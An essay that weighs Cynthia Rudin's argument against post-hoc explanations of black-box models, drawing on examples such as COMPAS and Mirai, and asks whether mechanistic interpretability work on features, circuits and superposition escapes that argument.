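# Does mechanistic interpretability escape the case against explaining black boxes after the fact?

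## Black boxes, interpretable models and reverse engineering

Mirai is a neural network that uses mammograms to estimate a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next few years. Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, report that it outperforms standard clinical risk models, but they call it a black box because nobody can follow how it reaches its estimate. A patient with a high score might ask why she got it. Defendants in the United States have reason to ask the same about COMPAS, a commercial score that judges use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again.

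There are broadly three ways to answer the patient. The clinic could replace Mirai with a model that people can understand. It could keep Mirai and fit an explanation to its outputs, for instance by finding which parts of the image affect the score. Or researchers could work out what the network's internal parts compute, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that such explanations are often unreliable and that interpretable models usually perform about as well as black boxes. One of her examples is a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" in the image. The word describes the X-ray machine and gives no direct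 information about the patient's body, so a network that relies on it may fail in a hospital with different equipment. Rudin wrote before mechanistic interpretability had its name. Whether her argument also applies to it depends partly on what there is to find inside a network.

### Weights, activations, layers and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For an image, the input numbers are the brightness values of the pixels. For text, they stand for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The numbers pass through a series of layers, and each layer consists of small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple non-linear function. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero:

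$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result, $a$, is the neuron's activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary from one mammogram to the next.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. A training program runs the network on examples and measures how far its outputs fall from the right answers, a quantity called the loss. It then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After many rounds the network performs well, but no person chose any of the weights, and nothing in the ordinary procedure favours weights that a person could understand.

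Most language models are transformers. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers process each token separately and contain what researchers call neurons. We can picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A single neuron is one direction in that space, and a weighted mix of neurons is another.

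### Two kinds of black box, and models people can read

Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for any human to understand, and also for one whose owner keeps it secret. Deep networks like Mirai are the first kind, and COMPAS is the second. Experts designed COMPAS around more than 130 factors, and according to Rudin its documentation indicates that people could understand it if the company released it. Publishing every weight of a large network would give researchers something to study, but it would hardly help the patient understand the model.

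Rudin describes an inherently interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that people can use or follow it. Her courtroom example is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everybody else it predicts no arrest. An algorithm called CORELS found the list in data from Broward County, Florida, by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. A defendant can check the whole model against her own record in a minute.

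A short list of rules suits a table of ages and offences but would be hopeless for pixels. Rudin therefore declines to give one definition of interpretability for all fields. In some fields the useful constraint is brevity, while in others it may be that the predicted risk can only rise as some quantity rises, or that the model reasons by comparison with known cases. She also describes a spectrum from models whose variables a person can understand together to models that are only lightly constrained.

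AsymMirai, which Donnelly and colleagues built as an alternative to Mirai, is partly a black box and partly interpretable. It bases its prediction on differences between the left and right breast. According to *Researchers Develop Deep Learning Model to Predict Breast Cancer*, from the Radiological Society of North America, the team kept Mirai's deep-learning "front end" and replaced the rest with an interpretable module. A radiologist can follow the comparison, but a deep network still produces what is being compared.

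### Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP

A saliency map marks the pixels to which an output is most sensitive. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the score that an image classifier gives to a class, such as "dog", and computed its derivative with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a slight change to that pixel would change the score a lot. The map shows the size of each derivative as brightness, and producing it takes only one backward pass through the network. It relies on a linear approximation to the network, so it holds only for small changes to that one image.

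LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a model's output for a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to these results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. If a model has labelled a patient as having flu, the explanation might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the label and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

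Such a list can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out the proceeds of joint work. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, begin with the average prediction, reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far each moves the expected output. Because the order matters, they average over all possible orders. Take an invented risk score that averages 10. Knowing only the defendant's age moves it to 20, knowing only the prior offences moves it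 to 30, and knowing both moves it to 60. Age contributes 10 if revealed first and 30 if revealed second, so its share is 20. Offences contribute 20 or 40, so theirs is 30. The shares always add up to the prediction:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the average and the other terms are the inputs' shares (10 + 20 + 30 = 60). With many inputs there are too many orders and combinations to try, so in practice software estimates the shares from samples.

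LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP only require running the model, so they work on secret models as well as complicated ones. A saliency map requires the network's derivatives, and so access to the network itself. All three identify which parts of the input mattered to the output, such as pixels, words or entries on a form.

### The comparison with decompiling

Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", explains the idea through software. Programmers write source code with named variables, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without the names. A reverse engineer who has only the binary can still work out what the program does. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022, matches the parts like this:

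| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary instructions | Weights |
| Processor that runs them | Architecture (how the layers fit together) |
| Contents of memory during a run | Activations |
| A variable | A neuron, or a direction in activation space |

Olah studies the weights because a network that takes images has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. A method such as a saliency map covers only the neighbourhood of one image, whereas the weights are a finite description of what the network does on every input. There may be hundreds of billions of weights, but operating systems are also very large, and people have often managed to understand those. Olah concludes that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program, with no standard method and no short answer.

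The comparison with reverse engineering a compiled program is too favorable to mechanistic interpretability in one respect. Nobody wrote source code for a trained network, as someone did for the program, so there may be no readable version to recover.

The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" has also changed. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term to Olah's wish to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which were increasingly doubted at the time. They count four current meanings, the loosest of which covers all interpretability research. The strictest covers only work that identifies causal mechanisms inside the model, between input and output. The field's best claim to offer something that LIME and SHAP do not rests on this strict definition, but much work carrying the label does not meet it.

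### Features and circuits

A reverse engineer has to find a program's variables before its instructions make sense. The corresponding unit in a neural network is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that become active when a curve of a particular orientation appears in part of the picture. As the picture rotates, the neuron gradually becomes inactive and the one for the next orientation becomes active.

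A circuit is a set of features, together with the weights that join them, that carries out a particular behaviour. In the same network, Olah and colleagues looked at how a simple curve detector feeds a more sophisticated one in the next layer. The connection is a five-by-five grid of weights, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve. They read these weights as a procedure in which the later neuron becomes active when the earlier one has found pieces of curve in the right places. To test this reading, they set weights by hand to follow that procedure, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. They also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand.

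The definition of a feature is less settled than these examples suggest. Olah's easy definition is a meaningful property that a person can put into words, but he is dissatisfied with it because it excludes features for which humans have no concept. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) prefer to define features as the basic units of a representation, which don't break down into simpler independent units, whether or not people understand them. By that definition, people might be unable to understand even a correct account of a network.

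### Superposition

Some neurons are harder to interpret than curve detectors. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which makes it very hard to read algorithms off the weights.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks, one of which had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the five features must interfere with each other. If they are spread evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature present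 at strength 1 produces values of about 0.31 for its two neighbours and negative values for the other two. A bias of −0.31 cancels the neighbours' values and ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, leaving only the feature that is present.

Errors can arise when two features occur together. If the first and third are present, each registers only 0.19, while the absent second feature, which lies between them, registers 0.62 and is the only one left after the bias is applied. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, because such collisions are then rare. Large networks have room for far more features than this example, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

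Interpretability researchers adopted sparse autoencoders to undo the mixing. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one on a small language model to rewrite its activations as combinations of a few active features. These features typically combine very many neurons, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that this makes the circuits between features unmanageable. Researchers therefore turned to transcoders, which imitate a layer's computation and not just its activations.

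Researchers have recently begun to disagree about how much mixing there is to undo. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its famous early examples. Cammarata attributes the mixing in InceptionV1 to flaws in its architecture. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, but concedes that the figure depends on what counts as a single function.

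Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar result by examining what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel, and it adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

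A network with readable neurons would still be large, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number, and the largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which has more to hold in less space, but not in the neurons. The findings on neurons are only weeks old and rest on a handful of models, but they come from separate groups using different measurements. If they hold up, researchers can study many circuits in the original network without first training a second network to translate it.

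## Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

By an "explanation" Rudin means a second model that somebody builds to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour, as LIME does with its small linear models. Her argument concerns decisions that can seriously harm people, and the search for faults in a model. She accepts black boxes as research tools, for instance to find out how accurate a model could be. She does not set her points out as a formal argument, but they fit together like this:

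1. An explanation that is a separate model cannot match the original everywhere.
2. Even where the outputs of the two models match, their reasons may differ.
3. A true explanation may leave out too much to be useful.
4. A black box with an explanation makes decisions harder to combine with outside knowledge and easier to get wrong.
5. An equally accurate interpretable model is usually available.

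Conclusion: for high-stakes decisions, people should use the interpretable model.

Premise 5 could almost support the conclusion by itself, since a readable model that is just as accurate as a black box is worth having even if explanations of black boxes are quite good. Without it, the other four premises would show that explained black boxes are risky, but a hospital might still reasonably prefer Mirai to a less accurate model. The evidence for premise 5 is a separate subject, so what follows covers the other four.

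### Must a faithful explanation be the model itself?

Rudin supports Premise 1 by arguing that if an explanation matched the original model completely, it would be equal to the original, and nobody would need the original. So if the original is too complicated to understand, any explanation that people can understand must differ from it somewhere. In her example, an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time. It is wrong one time in ten, and people who don't know whether their case is one of those can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. The 90% is illustrative and may be too high. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites tests in which the best method only approached 85% agreement, with LIME often lower.

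The 90% example is weaker than it looks, because people can often tell when the explanation model and the black box disagree. A court with access to both could run them on the same defendant and discard the explanation if the outputs differed. If the outputs matched, the worry in premise 2 would remain, that the two models reached the same output for different reasons.

The dilemma depends on what "completely faithful" means. Behavioural faithfulness means that an explanation correctly predicts the model's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness means that it correctly describes the steps the model computes. The dilemma holds for behavioural faithfulness, because a readable model that always gave the same answers could replace the black box. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends post-hoc explanations but grants this. Still, it would be odd to count that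 outcome against explanation. Source code recovered from a binary computes the same function as the binary, and it is valuable because people can read it. Rudin's answer is that a model that can be explained this way was interpretable all along. That is fair as a definition, but nobody could have known it before explaining the model.

The dilemma also doesn't cover explanations of single decisions. In an appendix, Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if any one of a long list of conditions holds, such as "at least one recent delinquency" together with a high percentage of delinquent trades. The model refuses any applicant who meets that condition, whatever else is in her file, so the bank can show her that one condition as the explanation. It is exactly true and far shorter than the model, which might contain hundreds of conditions. The bank can look it up because the model is a list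 of such conditions. With a neural network, someone would have to find a sufficient condition and show that it is sufficient. That may be very hard, but it doesn't mean the explanation must be false.

So premise 1 holds when the explanation is a readable substitute for the whole network and the network is too complicated to understand. It does not show that every explanation of the network is wrong.

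### Race and the COMPAS score

An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them, because inputs are correlated. Rudin imagines a black box that predicts arrests from age and criminal history but not race. In her data, race is correlated with both. An explanation model could therefore predict the outputs fairly well with the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", and a judge who read it would be badly misinformed. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

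She thinks something like this happened in the best-known dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Part of its evidence was a regression on 6,172 people in Broward County, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The regression estimated how the odds of a medium or high score varied with race, sex, age, prior offences, the degree of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. With the other factors held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. The reporters wrote that they had "isolated the effect of race".

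Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to reconstruct part of the secret COMPAS formula. According to its documentation, COMPAS adds up weighted factors, and only age and age at first arrest can lower the total. The lowest scores at each age should therefore belong to people with no earlier record and depend on age alone. Under the documented formula, these minimum scores would fall in a straight line as age rises, but they actually fall by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 up to age 50 and 0.021 after that.

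The researchers then subtracted this age effect from each person's score and trained several machine-learning models to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. The most accurate model had a typical error of 0.506 with race and 0.520 without it, so race hardly helped. For each model of COMPAS that used race, they found another that performed almost as well without it. This is good evidence for premise 2, because the researchers could not tell from the outputs which account was right.

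Their criticism of ProPublica is less convincing in its details. They object that the regression assumes a linear effect of age, but the published version has no linear age term and sorts people into three bands: under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45. These bands are crude, and by the reconstruction the age component falls by about 0.8 points between 25 and 45, so the race coefficient could still reflect age differences within a band. The reporters also never claimed that race was an input, and ProPublica noted that it is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores. The reporters ran the regression to look for a disparity, so it is a little unfair to judge it as a failed copy of COMPAS.

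Another of ProPublica's findings does not depend on the regression. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues reply that these rates ignore age and criminal history, and that a model using only age would look equally unfair. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that the reporters had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown bias. Much of this dispute is about what fairness requires.

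Premise 2 also applies to the reconstruction, which is also an account fitted to outputs. Rudin and colleagues had no data for the 22 items on work, education and drug use that feed into the general score, and they concede that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm their hypotheses. The criminal records they did have predicted the remainder poorly. They suggest that COMPAS may depend heavily on questions closely related to social class, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. Anyone with the formula could check this by reading the weights.

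### A husky and a flute

Premise 3 allows that an explanation may be true. Rudin's example is a photograph of a Siberian husky with two saliency maps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both may be right about which pixels matter, but they don't show why those pixels should count towards a dog in one case and a musical instrument in the other. According to Rudin this happens often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. She also criticises researchers for publishing only the map for the correct label. A map that highlights the dog looks like a good reason to answer "dog" if readers can't see that the map for the flute is essentially the same.

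How much this matters depends on what people want the explanation for. Fleisher recalls a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME's output showed the snow and greyed out the animal, which exposed the fault. Rudin herself says that even an explained black box would have revealed that the X-ray network relied on the word "portable". Knowing which part of an image a model uses can expose its reliance on something plainly irrelevant, but it helps much less when the model uses the right part in the wrong way.

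### Outside knowledge and typing errors

COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that alongside the score themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Judges could see from a readable model that the current charge is missing, but with a black box they cannot easily tell whether the score already reflects what they know, or how far to adjust it if it does not.

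Rudin sees a similar problem in counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would reverse a decision. A bank might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more in savings, even though a job paying $500 more a week would also have been enough. The useful explanation is the change she could make most easily, but the bank does not know enough about her life to identify it.

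Premise 4 is also about plain mistakes. People fill in the long COMPAS form by hand. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error on a form is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

Rudin says, more cautiously, that more than one form in two would contain an error. But the risk score probably uses far fewer than 130 items. equivant, the vendor of COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a different study, that most of the 137 items record a defendant's needs and play no part in predicting risk. Rudin and colleagues' own reading of the documentation is that the general score uses about 28 items, including the two ages. At the same error rate, about 25% of forms would contain an error that could affect the score. For a rule list that needs only age, sex and the number of prior offences, the figure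 would be about 3%.

Mistakes can still have disastrous results when the model is simple. Rudin and colleagues describe a case in California where somebody mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a very simple scoring system, and the man went free before his trial and murdered a bystander. But a simple, public model gives people a better chance of finding such a mistake and proving that it mattered. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after he was denied parole, and he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the error had affected his score.

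His problem was that the formula was secret, and the typing errors come from the length of the form. Neither has much to do with the complexity of neural networks, and a network that reads a mammogram needs no such form. One part of premise 4 still applies to neural networks, because a hospital that adds an explanation model to a network has two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

### The comparison with idealised models in science

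Premises 1 and 2 may count less against explanations than Rudin supposes. Fleisher restates the criticism as a "rationalization objection": explanation models compute a different function from the black box and match its outputs imperfectly, so they probably give people little understanding of it. He accepts both observations but rejects the conclusion, because scientists learn true things from models they know are false. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas with a law that treats its molecules as if they did not interact, although they do. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually.

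An explanation can leave out details without saying anything false, just as a street map without footpaths may be correct in everything it shows. Philosophers call this abstraction, and reserve "idealisation" for models that replace something true with something false. Fleisher mentions the distinction and sets it aside, but it matters here because Rudin's claim that "Explanations must be wrong" does not follow from explanations being short if they only omit details. The single line that explains a refused loan is an explanation of this kind.

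LIME needs the stronger defence because it represents a network as a weighted sum, which the network is not, and assigns no influence to some inputs that have a little. Fleisher defends these falsehoods on the grounds that they make the explanation simple enough to follow, show what made no important difference, and remove true patterns that would distract from the ones people care about. For example, a loan applicant may want to know that a slightly higher income would have changed the result, but have little use for knowing what would happen if her existing loans were enormously larger.

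Sullivan supplies much of a reply for Rudin. On one influential account, an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The ideal gas law meets this condition at low pressure and high temperature. Physicists can add the interactions between molecules back as further terms and see that they contribute almost nothing, and they know to use another equation when the pressure is high. A model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021 did not meet the condition. To save computation, the model let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further, so it attributed too much of the pollution to farms.

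One could test LIME similarly by removing every input that it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the black box still gives the same decision. Sullivan knows of no experiment that does exactly this, but cites results suggesting that LIME and SHAP would not pass reliably. For example, Dylan Slack and colleagues hid the feature that mattered most to a classifier from both methods. A defendant looking at a bar chart of influences also has no idea which bars to doubt, whereas physicists know where the gas law is false. Fleisher concedes that different methods often disagree about the same decision and that successful uses may be rare so far. He claims only that they are possible in principle.

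The comparison with science also fails because physicists have to simplify their account of a gas, since they cannot exchange it for one that is easier to understand, whereas a court can replace COMPAS with a shorter model. If premise 5 is true, nobody needs to accept a useful falsehood about why a person stays in jail, but Fleisher's defence becomes much more attractive if the premise is false.

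### Explanations in scientific research

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends using explanations for a different purpose, to learn about the world from models trained on scientific data. The defence covers models that researchers can inspect freely and explanation methods that do better than chance. Oh's main idea is that an explanation need only be true within limits that its users state openly. For example, attributions from a diagnostic model might suggest a biological mechanism, which researchers would test against other evidence. They would then use the result to refine their interpretation of the model.

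Oh also compares explanations of networks with those that human experts give. In studies Oh cites, what experts attended to often differed from the reasons they reported, yet people still trust experts with a good track record. This comparison seems to me to prove less than Oh wants, because a good track record is a reason to trust experts' answers, not their account of how they reached them.

 

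Oh also answers Rudin directly, arguing that an interpretable model is itself a simplified picture of the world, so it seems inconsistent to accept that simplification and reject a simplified picture of a network. But while a rule list may wrongly predict who will be arrested, the rule it shows is always the actual reason for the prediction, whereas an explanation of COMPAS may give the wrong reason. In research that risk is often tolerable, because a wrong explanation may just lead to a failed experiment, but a parole hearing isn't followed by an experiment that could reveal the mistake.

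Even in research, explanations support weaker conclusions than many scientists hope. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even if a model predicted a phenomenon perfectly and an explanation described the model perfectly, nothing would follow about how the phenomenon works. Researchers check the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and they check the explanation by comparing it with the model, but neither comparison involves the process that produced the outcomes.

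Their clearest example comes from networks that Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps indicated that the networks relied partly on the markers that distinguish left from right in the image. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image confirmed this, because it changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Researchers needed knowledge of radiology and of where the images came from to tell the markers apart from signs of disease, since the maps did not distinguish them.

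Testing at new hospitals will not always expose the problem. Oh and Jin imagine that patients' position during the X-ray correlates with the diagnosis everywhere researchers can test. A network that used position would then make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, and more data of the same kind could not distinguish them. Researchers would have to alter the images or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Even a network that diagnosed every possible patient correctly might do so by steps unlike anything in the disease. An explanation of the network can therefore suggest hypotheses about the disease, but only outside evidence can make them worth taking seriously or show that they are true.

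Oh and Jin apply this limit to circuits too, because a circuit-level account, though more informative than a list of important inputs, is still about the network. But the limit gives interpretable models no advantage, since it also applies to them. Rudin writes that a variable's importance in a purely predictive model does not show that it causes the outcome. And a hospital deciding whether to keep an X-ray network mainly needs a fact about the network, such as whether it relies on the markers, which a faithful explanation can provide.

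### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban organisations from deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when there is an interpretable model that performs equally well. She suggests that selling a black box in such cases might count as false advertising. Companies would find it hard to charge for each use of a model made up of three rules that anyone can read, so she proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She concedes that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from work that would benefit society.

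Rudin's weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduced a black box to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation would at least have to try those methods, and it would risk public criticism if it did so carelessly. Rudin prefers either proposal to a right to an explanation alone, which an organisation might satisfy with an inaccurate or incomplete one.

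Both proposals depend on premise 5. Either would still allow a hospital to use a black box that outperformed every interpretable model, and the hospital's doctors and patients would still want to know how the black box reached its answers.

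## Whether reverse engineering counts as post-hoc explanation

Rudin's argument is mostly about second models fitted to the outputs of a black box. Researchers who read a network's weights are also trying to explain a black box after training, which Rudin told people to stop doing. But they don't fit a second model, so they could reasonably think her argument doesn't cover their work. Whether her premises apply to them depends on what "post-hoc" means, and people use the term in at least three ways.

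### Lipton's division

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, divided interpretability research into work on transparency, which addresses the question "how does the model work?", and work on post-hoc interpretation, which addresses "what else can the model tell me?" Lipton's examples of post-hoc interpretation include saliency maps, LIME, written justifications and lists of similar cases. A doctor may find it useful to know that a network classes a tumour as similar to several earlier malignant ones, even if nobody knows how the network computes the similarity. People explain their own decisions in much the same way, without knowing how their brains produced them.

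Transparency can apply to a whole model, to its parts or to its training algorithm. A whole model is transparent if a person can work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. Its parts are transparent if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A training algorithm is transparent if, for example, we can prove that it always reaches the same solution.

By these standards, a decision tree is not automatically transparent. A tree that is 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have more than a million endpoints, so nobody could take it all in, even though any single prediction needs only 20 answers. Lipton suggests that such a tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

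Mechanistic interpretability researchers ask Lipton's question about transparency of models that nobody built to be transparent. When Olah and colleagues explained what a curve detector's weights do, they were trying to make the parts of a finished network understandable. Lipton allows for this, writing that the division between transparency and post-hoc explanation is useful but not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques are used to find out what a model's parameters do, which is a question about transparency.

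### Three meanings of "post-hoc"

Somebody who calls a method post-hoc may mean any of the following:

- Timing: the method produces its account after training.
- Separate model: the method explains the original through another model that approximates it.
- Outputs only: the method justifies the model's outputs without describing how they arise.

Rudin's own work uses "post-hoc" in two of these senses. Her 2018 paper applies it to a separate explanation model. Chen, Bei and Rudin's *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) applies it to any analysis of a trained network, including attempts to work out what a single hidden unit represents. The outputs-only sense is closest to Lipton's. It also appears in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), which describes post-hoc explanations as attempts to show how a model behaved and why, but not how it functions.

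LIME is post-hoc in every sense, which may be why people rarely distinguished the senses. Other methods are harder to classify. A saliency map doesn't show how the network uses the highlighted pixels, but it is computed from the network's own derivatives, without a second model. A language model can also explain its own answer without a second model, but the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the answer.

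### What each premise depends on

Premise 1, that an explanation cannot match the original everywhere, concerns explanations that are separate models. An account that a researcher reads directly from the weights may still be incomplete or mistaken, but it involves no second model whose outputs could differ from the network's.

Premise 2, that models can produce the same outputs for different reasons, depends mainly on taking "post-hoc" to mean "based only on outputs". Outsiders couldn't tell whether COMPAS used race, because they could only compare its scores with those of their own models. The same problem can arise when researchers build a separate model to imitate a network's internal parts but judge it only by whether the final outputs agree.

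Premise 3, that a true explanation may leave out too much, also depends on the outputs-only meaning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares a saliency map to an estate agent's explanation that a house's price depends on its roof and backyard, with nothing more said. A better agent would compare the house with similar properties and show the calculation.

The only part of premise 4 that depends on the separate-model meaning of "post-hoc" is the claim that people will have two models to troubleshoot. The rest would be just as true if nobody had tried to explain the black box. Premise 5, that an equally accurate interpretable model is usually available, doesn't depend on any meaning of "post-hoc".

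None of the five premises depends on timing alone, but an objection from Chen and colleagues does. They criticise methods that look for a concept, such as "aeroplane", as a direction in a network's activations. Training never required the network to give each concept its own direction, so they see "no reason to believe" that it did.

A small invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and that pictures of beds give average activations of (10, 11) and pictures of aeroplanes (11, 10). The two directions from zero are almost the same, with a cosine similarity of

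$$\frac{10 \times 11 + 11 \times 10}{10^2 + 11^2} = \frac{220}{221} \approx 0.995$$

where 1 means identical. A researcher might conclude that the network hardly distinguishes beds from aeroplanes. But if we measure from the midpoint, (10.5, 10.5), the directions are exactly opposite. Chen and colleagues say that this particular problem is fairly easy to fix by centring the data. A similar one arises when the activations of different neurons are correlated, and centring does not remove it.

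This is a good reason not to assume that a network has a convenient structure, but it does little to show that the structure is absent. Nobody trained InceptionV1 to have curve detectors, yet researchers found them. If Cammarata is right, most neurons in at least one large language model have a single main function, although ordinary training did not require that either. People who explain a network after training therefore also have to show that this structure exists, which they may be able to do.

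### Where researchers put mechanistic interpretability

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, gives the classification least favourable to mechanistic interpretability. It lists sparse autoencoders and mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc methods, alongside LIME and SHAP, and contrasts them with "glass-box" models, whose decision logic people specify by design and keep small enough for humans to manage. This is roughly the timing meaning of "post-hoc". Rudin's 2018 definition of an explanation covered only separate models, and the 2021 survey extended the criticism to derivatives and measures of variable importance. The category has grown considerably, but the arguments against its original members do not automatically apply to the new ones.

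Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for large language models, because nobody knows how to design an interpretable one. They aim their main criticism at methods promoted as useful to "stakeholders", and exempt research on a model's internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. The exemption therefore depends on what researchers claim for their work. A circuit diagram would be exempt in a paper about how networks recognise curves, but not if a company gave it to radiologists as a reason to trust the network. The exemption is also narrower than it sounds, because the stakeholders include developers who want to debug their own models.

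One of Moshkovitz and colleagues' criticisms applies directly to sparse autoencoders. A LIME user has to decide how close an altered copy must be to count as a neighbour of the original case, and nobody has said exactly what that choice means for the explanation. They see the same gap when a researcher training a sparse autoencoder chooses how many features may be active at once.

In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) call a method "intrinsic", regardless of timing, if its readable parts lie on the model's critical computation path, so that changing them directly changes the output. They regard sparse autoencoders as post-hoc because these only approximate the activations, and probes as post-hoc because these find correlations without showing that the network uses what they find. They also count experiments that intervene on a network's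 own parts as post-hoc. They write that such experiments are more faithful but yield many small findings that are hard to combine into an account of the whole model.

The test does not support that last classification. A curve detector in InceptionV1 is readable, it lies on the computation path, and changing it changes what later layers receive. By the path criterion, it should count as an intrinsic readable part. It fails only if we also require that somebody designed it to be readable. Gao and colleagues do require this elsewhere, when they describe intrinsic methods as building transparency into the architecture and training. They also count some designed models as intrinsic even though information can bypass the readable concepts through a side channel. Under the design requirement, an ordinary network would not be intrinsic even if all its neurons turned out to be readable.

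It is fair to complain that findings are hard to combine, but that complaint is about how much researchers have explained so far. It would be odd if a method stopped being post-hoc once researchers had used it to explain enough.

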